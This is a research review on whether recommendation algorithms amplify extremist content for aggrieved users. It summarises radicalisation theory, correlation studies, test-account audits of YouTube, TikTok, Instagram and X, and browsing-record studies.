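Relative deprivation is central to many theories of radicalisation. It depends on how people think they are doing compared with others, so it can explain why some terrorists are well off and educated. But *Individual Differences in Personality Moderate the Effects of Perceived Group Deprivation*, a study based on a UK survey, notes that the vast majority of people who feel deprived in this way never radicalise.

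Randy Borum's four-stage model describes how a sense of deprivation might turn into hatred. *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026) summarises the stages as "It's not right", "It's not fair", "It's your fault" and finally "You are evil", at which point violence seems justified. Extremist content could contribute at any stage, for example by giving someone with a complaint a person or group to blame.

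The psychologist Arie Kruglanski bases his theory of extremism on the need to matter. *From Oppression to Violence* lists three kinds of event that, in his theory, can set off a search for significance: losing it, for instance through humiliation; facing a threat to it, such as possible rejection; and getting a chance to gain a great deal of it, perhaps as a hero or martyr. To become an extremist, a person also needs a narrative that justifies violence and a network of people who support it. In this account, Tom's humiliation may matter more than his lost wages. A recommender could supply the narrative through posts and part of the network by suggesting accounts. It could do the same for someone who wants glory but has no grievance, and a study confined to aggrieved users would miss that person.

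*Grassroots community actors leading the way* reports that Kruglanski and colleagues analysed people with extremist ideologies and found that those who had failed at work, been rejected or suffered abuse were more likely to pursue their ideological goals. Because everyone in the analysis already had an extremist ideology, it can't show that such experiences lead people to adopt one.

### How strongly each kind of dissatisfaction predicts radical views

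*Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of 127 earlier studies from democratic countries, published up to March 2020. It reports correlations (*r*), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. "Radical attitudes" here means supporting or justifying political violence.

| Kind of dissatisfaction | Nearest measure | Correlation with radical attitudes |
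|---|---|---|
| Unhappiness with one's life | Life satisfaction | −0.19 |
| Relative deprivation, personal | Feeling unfairly treated compared with others | 0.11 |
| Relative deprivation, group | Feeling that one's group is unfairly treated | 0.16 |
| Political distrust | Trust in institutions | −0.17 |
| Resentment of another group | Seeing another group as a threat to one's own group's survival | 0.35 |

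The negative figures mean that satisfied and trusting people tend to hold less radical attitudes. All these relationships are modest. If answers to both sets of questions followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that about 55% of people who feel their group is more deprived than average also hold more radical attitudes than average, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. With a correlation of 0.35, the share would be 61%.

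Resentment has the strongest link to support for violence, but the questions used to measure it overlap with that outcome. Someone who believes another group threatens their own group's survival is already close to thinking violence against that group is justified.

Unemployment had a correlation of only 0.05 with radical attitudes, and depression had none. Thrill-seeking (0.31) and a criminal record (0.29) were more strongly correlated with these attitudes than most forms of dissatisfaction were. Group deprivation was more strongly related to people's own willingness to use violence (0.36) than to their approval of it. The correlation between personal deprivation and willingness to use violence was 0.14 and not statistically significant. This suggests researchers should ask Tom how he thinks workers like him are treated, as well as how he is doing himself.

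Later reviews have found much the same. *Predictors of Political Violence Outcomes among Young People* (Jahnke, Abad Borger and Beelmann, 2022) reports correlations with political violence outcomes of 0.19 for group deprivation and 0.30 for a perceived threat to the group's survival or resources. *Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) pooled data on 30,082 people to test whether unmet needs, such as belonging and respect, are associated with extremism. People whose needs were satisfied were only slightly less extreme (−0.09). Extremism was more strongly associated with how much people wanted such things (0.21). A person who badly wants respect may therefore be more receptive to extremism than one who merely lacks it.

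Correlations like these overlap, because an angry person may also feel deprived and distrustful. Bélanger and colleagues therefore put the 12 strongest correlates of willingness to use violence into the same statistical models. They surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries between January and May 2023. Readiness to justify violence, obsessive commitment to a cause and perceived discrimination stood out. In the main model, perceived discrimination had the weakest link of the three, with a slope within countries of 0.24, compared with 0.42 for justifying violence and 0.29 for obsessive commitment. Among 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain, its slope was 0.16, and the margin of error included zero.

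This is good evidence that perceived mistreatment contributes something beyond the other factors, but we can learn little from it about people like Tom. In most countries without a Muslim majority, the researchers recruited only supporters of the main governing party and asked, for instance, whether people had talked down to them for supporting it.

### Why a common trait predicts a rare outcome poorly

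Wolfowicz and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of people with radical views ever commit radical violence. Grievance is far more common than violence, which limits how well it can predict violence. An invented population of one million users, a fifth of whom are aggrieved, can illustrate this limit.

| | Later commit violence | Never do | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggrieved users | 60 | 199,940 | 200,000 |
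| Other users | 40 | 799,960 | 800,000 |

Aggrieved users are six times as likely as other users to become violent. Police who watched every aggrieved user would have to watch 3,333 people for each future attacker they covered, and would still miss 40 of the 100 attackers. The correlation between grievance and violence is 0.01. Even if all 100 attackers had been aggrieved, the correlation would be 0.02, because so few aggrieved people attack anyone.

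Some published correlations with violence are much higher. Wolfowicz and colleagues give 0.37 for recent job loss, based on two estimates. But several of the studies of violent conduct in their review compare terrorists with other people, so terrorists make up a far larger share of the sample than of any population. Correlations from such samples can't be used to estimate how well a trait would identify attackers among a platform's users.

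Combining many traits could improve prediction, but there is no agreed way to combine them. Brooks and Greenberg (2021), in *Mental health, complex needs and vulnerability to radicalisation*, examined 27 systematic reviews, which all appeared to agree that no single profile describes a person at risk. The reviews were mostly poor, with an average quality score of 30.6%. Researchers have also done little testing of professional risk-assessment tools for extremism. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools* (2025) found only 20 eligible studies among 10,859 records.

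### The Christchurch attacker and YouTube

Researchers can also start with people who became violent and trace their histories. On 15 March 2019, a 28-year-old Australian murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. The Royal Commission of Inquiry's *Ko tō tātou kāinga tēnei* (2020) describes a man who behaved in racist ways from a young age, had no close friends, and seems to have grown resentful because of his life experiences. According to RNZ's *Christchurch gunman's racist views traced to when he was 12*, the Commission attributed his radicalisation to the far-right material he consumed while isolated.

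The attacker said that he did not often comment on far-right sites and that YouTube was a "far more significant source of information and inspiration". The Commission accepted this because the evidence it had seen suggested that he made more substantial use of YouTube than of message boards such as 4chan. According to Lawfare, much of the reaction to the Commission's report centred on YouTube and its algorithm.

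The finding supports the view that YouTube mattered to him. It is weaker evidence that recommendations did, since people also reach videos through searches, subscriptions and links. YouTube can't have been the source of his first racist views. He was 12 in about 2003, and the site opened in 2005. It could still have hardened those views or directed them at Muslims.

Researchers have since challenged his account. *Christchurch gunman discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out* reports that he spent four years posting anonymously on 4chan about the need to attack people of colour in significant places, including places of worship. In their 2026 book *He Told Us*, Chris Wilson and Michal Dziwulski criticise the Commission for relying on his word. They also complain that investigators barely looked into his use of Discord, a chat service, according to the World Socialist Web Site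 (2026), a partisan outlet. 4chan shows every visitor the same threads, so if it influenced him more than he admitted, personalised recommendations explain less of his radicalisation.

Even a complete record of what an attacker watched would not show how it affected him. Suppose every attacker in a country had watched far-right videos. If only 5% of similar men who never attacked anyone had watched as many, watching them would be a strong warning sign, but if 95% had, it would be almost no sign. Researchers who study only attackers can't distinguish these cases.

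Researchers have used comparison groups to overturn plausible explanations of terrorism. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe a study of 140 Dutch people who had tried to become foreign fighters, 60% of whom showed evidence of psychological problems. That figure alone doesn't show that mental illness is a cause. UK surveys found that people with depression or anxiety were no more likely than others to support terrorism, and sometimes less likely. Another study found that 90% of Palestinian terrorists had full-time jobs, compared with 60% of the general population, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unemployment led to terrorism.

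Comparing attackers with the general population shows what is unusual about them, but researchers need to compare them with non-violent people who share their views to find out what distinguishes those who act. To learn whether recommendations contributed, researchers would need non-violent people who had similar grievances and used the same platform at the same time. They would have to sample this group separately from the attackers, because attackers are too rare to turn up in an ordinary survey.

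### Three ways to measure grievance

A survey can cover every part of a grievance, with questions about what happened, whether it was unfair, whom it affected and who was to blame. But the wording of a question can cause errors. Bélanger and colleagues, for example, measured group deprivation partly by asking whether supporters of a party should have the same opportunities as others to improve their lives, and a contented supporter could agree. People may also conceal views they expect the researcher to dislike, and those who distrust institutions may refuse to take part, which would leave many aggrieved people out of the sample.

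Researchers could avoid some of these problems by looking at past behaviour, such as searches about layoffs, angry comments or subscriptions to political channels in the months before a study. These records don't depend on users' memory or honesty, but they are ambiguous because a journalist may search for factory closures as often as a laid-off factory worker does. Records from one platform also miss what people do elsewhere. YouTube's records would not have included the Christchurch attacker's posts on 4chan, and he often deleted data.

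A measure of grievance can also be circular. If researchers count watching extremist videos as a sign of grievance, they will find that aggrieved users watch extremist videos, whatever the recommender does.

Finally, a platform could infer grievance from everything it has logged about a user. This would cover people who never answer surveys, and it would draw on the same information as the recommender. However, the platform might mistake a trade unionist who argues with people like Tom for one of them. It would also need survey answers from some users to train and check the model, so the survey's errors would carry over into the model. The model's output could change whenever engineers retrained it. Privacy law also restricts inferences about political opinions.

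Even a fairly accurate model would misclassify many people. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are aggrieved, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of them and 80% of the rest. It labels 260 people as aggrieved, but 180 of them aren't. Now suppose the recommender triples exposure to extremist content for aggrieved users and leaves it unchanged for the others, and that both groups have the same exposure under the baseline. Researchers would measure amplification of about 1.6 among the people labelled aggrieved, instead of the true 3, and a small study might miss the effect altogether.

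A survey is therefore the best starting point, but researchers should keep its results separate from the behavioural records. They need both to test whether aggrieved users behave in ways the system can detect, and merging them into a single score would make that test impossible.

### Why the survey has to come first

Because extremist content can itself create grievances, the timing of the survey can change a study's result.

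In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users, 100 are aggrieved. The recommender doesn't use grievance as an input, and it shows a lot of extremist content to 10% of the aggrieved users (10 people) and 10% of the others (90 people). The content then gives 30 of those 90 a grievance.

| When researchers measure grievance | Aggrieved users who saw a lot | Other users who saw a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Before exposure | 10 of 100 (10%) | 90 of 900 (10%) |
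| After exposure | 40 of 130 (31%) | 60 of 870 (7%) |

Researchers who surveyed people only afterwards would conclude that the system showed extremist content to aggrieved users more than four times as often as to other users, although it treated both groups alike.

Most research on risk factors measures everything at a single point in time. This was true of 186 of the 206 samples that Wolfowicz and colleagues included, so their correlation of 0.26 between exposure to radical media and radical attitudes can't show which came first. The few studies that followed people over time left little time between measurements, and Jahnke and colleagues found only seven such studies of young people.

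A later survey can still help show whether exposure created new grievances. But researchers shouldn't use its answers to decide who was aggrieved at the start, or adjust for them when estimating how exposure affects beliefs. If a video radicalises Tom by giving him someone to blame, comparing him only with people who ended up equally aggrieved would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure.

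A survey at the start of a study can show how the system treats people who are already aggrieved, but not where their grievances came from. Most adults have used these platforms for years, so earlier recommendations may have contributed. Some researchers have linked YouTube users' survey answers about racial resentment to their later browsing, so they at least measured the resentment first. To study how grievances begin, researchers could survey workers repeatedly before and after a factory closes. The closure has a known date and wasn't caused by recommendations, so researchers could see whether workers began blaming immigrants before or after their feeds filled with posts blaming immigrants.

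## What have audits with test accounts found?

In an audit, researchers create test accounts, record what the platform recommends to them and compare the results. They know everything the platform can have learned from a test account because it starts without the years of earlier recommendations that anyone who joins a study has received. However, a test account has no grievance, so researchers can at best make it behave as an aggrieved person would.

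### How an audit works

Suppose researchers want to know how YouTube responds to an interest in far-right videos.

1. They create several accounts that look alike to the platform, with the same age, country and type of device.
2. They give each account a history, for example by having it watch 100 far-right videos.
3. They let it follow a rule, such as "always play the next recommended video" or "watch anything about immigration to the end and skip the rest".
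4. They record every recommendation and label it. People can label a few thousand items by hand, while larger audits rely on lists of known channels or on an AI model.
5. They do the same with control accounts, which differ in only one respect, such as having watched sport instead.

Without control accounts, researchers can't tell whether the far-right history caused the recommendations they saw, since YouTube might have shown the same videos to everyone that week. They also need several accounts of each kind, because two accounts with identical histories can receive different feeds.

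Comparing test accounts with a control account shows how the system responds to behaviour. Measuring amplification also requires a baseline feed, such as a chronological one. Among the audits described here, only those of Gab and X included one.

Audits with test accounts can test some of the claim's five links. If the accounts open both the recommended feed and the baseline feed, researchers can find out whether the recommender shows more extremist content than the baseline does. They can also find out whether this difference depends on how an account behaves, but the result only applies to aggrieved users if the researchers know how such users behave. By changing what an account does, they can test whether behaviour changes recommendations, which is half of the feedback loop. They can't test whether recommendations change behaviour, because a preset rule determines how the account responds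 to what it sees. Audits also can't show whether aggrieved users behave in detectable ways, which requires studying real aggrieved users, or whether exposure changes beliefs or conduct.

### Audits before 2025

An influential early study, published in 2020 by Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, mapped the paths between communities on YouTube using about two million recommendations involving three groups of channels. The "Intellectual Dark Web" discusses contentious subjects such as race and IQ, the "alt-lite" flirts with white supremacist ideas while disowning them, and the "alt-right" openly supports ideas such as a white ethnostate. According to a summary by Whittaker and colleagues, YouTube often suggested Intellectual Dark Web and alt-lite content, and a viewer who had reached those communities could find the alt-right through recommended channels. But no account watched anything, so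 the study shows which paths existed, not how often YouTube would have offered them to someone with a particular history.

Whittaker and colleagues tested the effect of viewing history using three YouTube accounts. For a week in early 2019, the accounts did nothing but load the home page twice a day. In the second week, one account began watching ten recommended videos per visit, seven of them from far-right channels. The researchers labelled a video "extreme" if it legitimised or glorified violence or treated people as subhuman, and "fringe" if it was radical but didn't justify violence.

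Once the account started watching far-right videos, YouTube became twice as likely to show it extreme videos and 1.39 times as likely to show it fringe ones. YouTube also placed the extreme videos higher, at a median position of 5 out of 18, compared with 10 for moderate videos. The researchers used the same design on Reddit and found no significant effect. On Gab, a small network popular with the far right, they compared the "popular" and "controversial" feeds with a feed of the latest posts. Neither promoted extreme posts significantly, though technical failures at Gab limited this test to five sessions.

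Few audits define extremity as strictly as this one, which found that YouTube's recommendations responded to behaviour. But it had only one account for each treatment, and only 85 of the 1,443 videos were extreme. It also can't show how YouTube would have treated a newcomer, because every account already subscribed to ten far-right channels.

Facebook also ran its own tests. In 2019, a company researcher created an account for "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother in North Carolina, according to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021. The account followed Fox News and Donald Trump but showed no interest in conspiracy theories. Within two days, Facebook was recommending groups devoted to QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal of child abusers. The account didn't join them, yet within a week its feed was full of groups and pages that had broken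 Facebook's rules. This is only one account, and "extreme" here means QAnon or rule-breaking material, but notably the recommendations continued after the account had ignored them.

For ADL and Tech Transparency Project's *From Bad to Worse*, researchers set up accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube for six invented people of different ages and genders. They used the accounts to search for conspiracy theories as well as popular personalities and video games. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter then recommended hateful material, but YouTube did not.

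### 100,000 accounts on YouTube

The largest of these audits is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues. They submitted it in August 2022, so it describes YouTube around that time. They divided 100,000 test accounts into five political groups, from very left to very right, and had each account watch 100 videos that matched its politics, for 30 seconds each. They then recorded each account's home page and followed a trail of 20 "up next" recommendations.

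To place a video politically, the researchers looked at who had shared it on Twitter. They counted how many well-known left-wing (*L*) and right-wing (*R*) figures those people followed:

slant = (*R* − *L*) ÷ (*R* + *L*)

A video whose sharers followed 90 right-wing and 10 left-wing figures has a slant of +0.8. Anything from +0.6 to +1 counts as very right, and anything below −0.6 as very left.

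As very-right accounts followed the trail of recommendations, the average slant of the very-right videos they watched moved only from +0.77 to +0.79. The equivalent figure for very-left accounts moved from −0.75 to −0.79. The researchers also checked recommendations against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, including alt-right, QAnon and white identitarian ones. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth.

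These results measure different things, so they need not conflict. Slant describes a video's audience, not its message. A conspiracy video shared by people on the left and right would score near zero, while a Republican senator's speech could score as high as a white nationalist's. The averages also include only videos in the account's own category, so the average for very-right accounts had to fall between +0.6 and +1, whatever else YouTube recommended.

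Problematic channels are also too rare to change the average slant much. If the extra 1.3% of recommendations all had the maximum slant of +1 and replaced videos at +0.77, the average would rise by only 0.003 (0.013 × 0.23). But a small share of recommendations can reach many people over a long trail. About 36% of all accounts received at least one recommendation from a problematic channel, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right ones. Very-right accounts received 22,146 such recommendations, 38% more than centre accounts.

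The problematic share is closer to the claim's subject, but it doesn't measure extremist content. The lists include socialists, religious conservatives and critics of "social justice warriors", many of whom promote neither hatred nor violence. The lists are also incomplete. The full lists, which also cover ordinary channels, included 37.9% of the channels recommended at the first step and 21.6% of those recommended at the twentieth. Haroon and colleagues think this drop in coverage explains why the problematic share appeared to fall after the tenth step.

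### TikTok in September 2025

Two groups audited TikTok in the same month and reached conclusions that sound very different. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 64 accounts through US servers in September 2025, followed by four more in January 2026, for *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*. They gave each of the 64 a topic and a side to take on it. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 matching videos, and then spent about an hour a day on the For You feed for 15 days.

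A language model, GPT-4.1, checked each video's description and transcript for a match with the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and moved on from the others after a second or two. These accounts also responded to cooking videos, which served as a neutral comparison.

Half of the 64 accounts started by searching for cooking as well as a polarising topic, and recipes soon replaced the polarising topic almost entirely in their feeds. The other half started with only a polarising topic. The table gives the number of videos on each topic that TikTok showed to these 32 accounts, eight per topic.

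| Topic | Videos over 15 days |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccination | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Flat-earth videos increased at first, but cooking videos overtook them after five days, while political videos never lost their lead. Topic popularity can't fully explain this difference, because the leading hashtags for vaccination and US politics had been used a similar number of times. TikTok may have been suppressing topics that attract misinformation.

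The accounts interested in one side of US politics mostly continued to see that side, with no drift towards either side. The four January accounts, which liked videos from both sides, saw mostly videos opposing the right, and the share of these videos rose from about 85% to 90%. Earlier audits reviewed by Pecher and colleagues found that TikTok promoted right-leaning videos around the 2024 US election. Pecher and colleagues suggest that current events may have influenced their result, so neither finding can be assumed to be a permanent feature of TikTok.

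Cooking came out ahead partly because the accounts were set to like every recipe they saw, whereas someone who is angry about vaccines may have no interest in recipes. The audit also labelled videos by topic and opinion rather than extremism, and a video opposing vaccination is not in itself extremist content.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism, looked for more hateful material. ISD's *Amplifying Antisemitism* (May 2026) used ten accounts posing as British 15-year-olds. Four had left- or right-wing interests, two searched neutrally for news of the Israel–Palestine conflict, one searched for "manosphere" terms such as "alpha male", one searched for antisemitic terms, and two were controls. Analysts operated each account for 90 minutes, then a program ran it for 15 minutes a day over 14 days.

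The manosphere account received antisemitic conspiracy theories in its fifth 15-minute session. In the sixth, TikTok showed it four videos that supported Hitler and either denied or celebrated the Holocaust. One left-wing account, which had searched for climate protests and refugee support, received videos referring to a "Zionist occupied government" and others glorifying an Iranian general. The control accounts mostly received lifestyle videos.

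These videos include material that is extremist by any reasonable definition, and accounts received it within two hours without searching for anything of the kind. But *Amplifying Antisemitism* doesn't give the number of antisemitic videos each account saw, so nobody can calculate how much more the manosphere account received than the controls. Most of the antisemitic content was in a conspiracy category containing 233 of about 6,800 videos, which sets a rough upper limit of 465 antisemitic videos, or about 7% of the total.

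The analysts also used only one manosphere account, and they gave TikTok strong signals by watching relevant videos to the end and copying links to the most relevant ones. The other half of the study examined "Editor's Picks" on the video site Rumble, which are the same for every visitor, so this half did not test personalisation.

The two TikTok audits are compatible, because TikTok could be suppressing videos about vaccines while letting through hateful videos about politics. Political videos persisted in the American accounts' feeds, and in Britain the accounts with political interests were much more likely to receive antisemitic videos than those without.

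### Demonstrations on Instagram

Campaign groups and journalists have run many tests with one or two accounts. Without controls, these tests can't show why a feed filled with hateful material or how often that happens.

Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Algorithmic Escalation* (2026) describes two Instagram accounts that ran for three days in May 2026. One followed mainstream wellness creators and the other followed mainstream fitness creators, and both eventually received antisemitic content. Neither account searched for hateful content, which makes this test more informative than most such tests. But both accounts signalled an interest in self-improvement, and there was no account without that interest for comparison, so the test can't show whether the interest mattered.

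In the Instagram tests of November 2026, the recommendation system had more account activity to draw on. For Nexus Project's *A Guide To Antisemitism On The New Instagram* (2026), testers used a new account to search for "synagogue" and watch some of the videos Instagram suggested. According to Harrison Dupré, the first result on one new account showed an AI-generated rabbi welcoming the Antichrist and had more than a million views. More than half of the antisemitic posts that later filled that account's home feed came from verified accounts.

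When Harrison Dupré ran a similar test, the first searches for words such as "rabbi" returned a mixture of hateful posts and celebrations of Jewish culture. After some scrolling, the same searches returned almost nothing but bigotry and conspiracy theories. An account's history can therefore affect its search results as well as what Instagram recommends.

Meta replied that creating an account to engage with certain content is "not representative of any genuine, legitimate use case". Few people do join Instagram, search for "synagogue" and then open the antisemitic results, but someone newly curious about a conspiracy theory might do much the same. Meta did not dispute what the feed contained, and said it was improving its detection of coded antisemitic language.

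The Nexus Project blames Meta's decision in January 2025 to relax its moderation. If that decision left more hateful posts on Instagram, accounts would see more of them in every kind of feed, including a chronological one, even if the recommender hadn't changed. A better test would use two sets of accounts that make the same searches. One set would open the hateful results, and the other would open only harmless ones, such as a travel video about beautiful synagogues. If both sets also used a chronological feed, the researchers could separate the effect of the recommender from that of the posts available.

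According to Scoop's *Veckans gräv 40* (2026), reporters for the Swedish radio programme P3 Nyheter spent months posing as eight young voters in three parts of Sweden and examined more than 10,000 posts on TikTok and Instagram. Nazi and violent material appeared on TikTok within minutes, although the reporters had not searched for political content. The male profiles received far more political content than the female ones, but with only eight profiles, chance could explain part of the difference.

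### The amplification paradox

Test accounts that blindly follow recommendations may take paths that hardly any real users take, because real people rarely choose extreme content. This is the main objection to audits, and Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West described it in 2023 as the amplification paradox. Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts always followed the recommendations and that they had no data on what real users click.

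An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that 2% of the recommendations beside an ordinary video are extremist, and that 40% of those beside an extremist video are. A test account picks from each list at random. Ana, who has no grievance, is a tenth as likely to choose an extremist recommendation as an ordinary one. Tom, who blames immigrants for losing his job, is three times as likely. In the long run, their viewing settles at these levels:

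| Viewer | Extremist share of recommendations | Extremist share of videos watched |
|---|---|---|
| Test account | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Ana | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Tom | 7.6% | 15% |

All three use the same recommender, which doesn't learn from their choices. The test account overstates Ana's viewing of extremist videos by a factor of about 15 and understates Tom's by a factor of almost five. If the recommender did learn from their choices, it would show Ana fewer extremist videos and Tom more, which would make both errors larger.

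Audits probably exaggerate the danger for most people, as sceptics who raise this objection usually argue. But the claim is about aggrieved users, and for them an audit could just as easily understate it. Whether it does depends on how many people choose as Tom does, which an audit can't measure.

The objection is also weaker for TikTok and Instagram's Reels than for YouTube's home page. On YouTube's home page, people see a thumbnail and can decline to click on it. TikTok and Reels start playing the next video before the user has decided whether to watch it. Swiping away may reduce the number of such videos later, but the user has already seen part of this one.

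### Do AI agents solve the problem?

An AI agent running a test account can decline a recommendation. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024 and had GPT-4o choose what each one did. They wrote 14 personas using US census data and a survey-based classification of political views, and gave each persona 80 accounts. For each post, the model could like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

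Each account ran eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the For You feed and half on the chronological Following feed. Comparing the two feeds gives an amplification ratio, which most audits lack. The table puts the published results in the same form as the earlier examples.

| Type of post | Following feed | For You feed | Amplification | Extra posts per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.39 | 15 |
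| Polarising | 14.0% | 18.5% | 1.32 | 45 |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | 18.4% | 1.23 | 35 |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | 6.1% | 0.94 | −4 |

The small drop in left-leaning posts was not statistically significant. Posts counted as "toxic" if software rated their language as abusive, and as "polarising" if they set groups against each other in a moral conflict. Some extremist posts would fall into these categories, but so would many insults between ordinary partisans.

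Results varied widely between users, which the averages don't show. Amplification of toxic posts was 1.80 for left-leaning personas and 0.96 for right-leaning ones, and the second figure is not significantly different from no effect. An audit of accounts with a single political outlook would have missed this difference.

These ratios may understate what X's recommender adds, because the agents chose whom to follow from X's suggestions. The figures also predate the ranking code that X released in 2026.

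The researchers changed the age, sex or location that some accounts displayed, while keeping the persona the same. On average this made little difference, and no average effect was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Some results suggested that the effects varied between personas, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory.

Morosini and colleagues argue that agents can be used for such comparisons without imitating people faithfully, as long as they behave consistently and are realistic enough for X to personalise their feeds. That is a good argument for comparing two displayed ages, since any constant bias in GPT-4o's choices cancels out. It doesn't help with the amplification paradox, where the size of the effect depends on what people would choose. The researchers also note that the model's biases could affect the levels of amplification they measured.

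Their agents also differ from people in ways that could matter. The instructions allowed them to ignore at most four of every five posts, whereas a person can scroll past hundreds. They couldn't write posts or replies. The time a post stayed on screen depended on GPT-4o's response time, so an agent couldn't show boredom by scrolling quickly. The TikTok audit instead used its language model to recognise videos on a topic, and its accounts then liked every match, so they were selective but didn't simulate a user losing interest in the topic.

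Agents could still help test the claim about aggrieved users. Researchers could write pairs of personas that are identical except that one has lost a job and blames immigrants, then compare amplification for the two. The grievance would clearly come before the exposure. But the agent would act as GPT-4o predicts an aggrieved user would, and that prediction might be a stereotype. A commercial model trained to avoid endorsing hatred might also refuse to like posts that such a user would like.

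Researchers could check for both problems before running the audit. They would survey people about their grievances, write personas for the agents from the answers, and show the people and the agents the same posts, including extremist ones. If aggrieved people liked 10% of the extremist posts and their agents liked 1%, the audit would probably understate how much extremist content such people see. Other researchers have avoided inventing behaviour by giving programs the viewing histories of real users or by running audits on volunteers' own accounts.

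## What do the records of real users show?

Researchers with records of real users can see what people clicked, so they don't have to guess how a resentful user would respond to a recommendation. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the claim this way in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*. They linked Americans' survey answers about race and gender to records of what YouTube recommended to them and what they watched.

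### Resentful viewers on YouTube in 2020

The polling company YouGov surveyed 4,000 people for the study, including extra samples of people with high racial or gender resentment and of frequent YouTube users. Of these, 1,181 installed a browser extension. Between 21 July and 31 December 2020, the extension logged the pages they visited and saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, including the recommendations beside the video.

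Most participants answered the questions about resentment in late 2018, well before the viewing under study. One question was whether women who lose to men in a fair competition typically complain about discrimination. Somebody could agree without feeling wronged, so resentment as measured here overlaps with grievance but isn't the same.

To classify videos, the researchers combined lists of channels that academics, journalists and campaign groups had labelled. The 290 "extremist" channels include those of white supremacists and the alt-right. The 322 "alternative" channels try to make discredited views respectable by presenting them as marginalised. Joe Rogan's channel accounted for 22% of the time participants spent on alternative channels. Only the extremist list comes close to extremist content as defined here, and it includes every video those channels post, whatever its subject.

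Only 6.1% of participants watched anything from an extremist channel, and 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent watching those channels. That 0.6% is about seven people in this sample, and its margin of error runs from 0% to 4.6%. Chen and colleagues report that these heavy viewers spent a median of 16 hours a week on YouTube, compared with 12 minutes for all participants.

Resentment of women, measured as hostile sexism, strongly predicted extremist viewing. The researchers' model predicts 0.08 minutes a week on extremist channels for a person with the lowest hostile sexism score and 51 minutes for a person with the highest, though the plausible range for the second figure is 7 to 353. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model accounted for sexism. The two scores were so closely correlated (0.84) that they are hard to separate in a sample this small.

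Resentful users here watched more extremist videos on YouTube, so they behave differently, as the first link of the claim requires. But this difference may only reflect a taste for extremism.

People who already subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 85% of views of extremist-channel videos. About 47% of the views came directly after a visit to a page outside YouTube, compared with 41% for ordinary channels, and 9% came after a visit to a site such as Gab or 4chan.

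Recommendations followed the same pattern. Extremist channels accounted for 41% of the recommendations shown beside videos from extremist channels, but such recommendations were very rare beside mainstream news and ordinary videos. Subscribers to extremist channels made up about 3% of participants but received 45% of all recommendations to those channels, roughly 25 times as many per person as non-subscribers. Part of this gap may exist because subscribers watched more YouTube.

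The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", cases where a recommendation led someone to more extreme material than they had chosen themselves. Each row of the table adds a condition to those in the row above.

| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
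| They didn't subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They didn't subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| The channel was extremist rather than alternative | 0.002% | 1.0% |

These events make up a very small share of visits but involve a larger share of people. About one in six of those who watched any extremist-channel video had reached one through such a recommendation at least once. If the 1% figure held for 100 million viewers, a million of them would have followed such a recommendation in under six months.

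The count leaves out clicks on YouTube's home page, because the extension saved recommendations only from video pages. The researchers also had no baseline feed, so they could not calculate amplification.

### How did the subscriptions begin?

Suppose YouTube recommended an extremist channel to Tom in 2017, and he watched a few videos and subscribed. By 2020, he opens the channel's new videos as soon as they appear. The extension would record him as a subscriber watching a channel he had chosen. The last two subscription conditions in the table would also exclude him from the count of rabbit holes, even though a recommendation led him to the channel.

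The extension can't show when or why Tom subscribed to a channel, because it detected subscriptions from the button on each video page, which shows only whether he is subscribed. The 2018 survey also can't rule out that the videos made Tom more resentful. If they had done so during 2017, he would already have scored highly by the time YouGov questioned him.

Recommendations may also have already influenced most of the people they could before the study began. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users are receptive to extremist channels. If recommendations led 45 of them to subscribe before 2020 and two more during the study, researchers would count two rabbit holes, and the 45 earlier subscribers would seem to have sought the material out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties and describe their count as a lower bound.

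### Viewing across the web, 2016 to 2019

Some browsing records go back further. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, used a panel run by the audience-measurement company Nielsen. It recorded 21 million YouTube video views by 309,813 Americans on desktop computers from January 2016 to December 2019. The researchers took their political labels from earlier studies, so "far right" means channels that those studies had called, for example, alt-right.

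The researchers reasoned that if recommendations were driving people to the far right, views of far-right videos should often follow other YouTube videos. They found that 36% did, and another 8% followed a visit to YouTube's home page, which also shows recommendations. A recommendation could therefore have played a part in 44% of far-right views, compared with 51% for mainstream left-leaning channels. Links from other websites preceded 41% of far-right views. These figures are approximate because the panel's software may not have recorded when a video playing in a background tab led to the next one.

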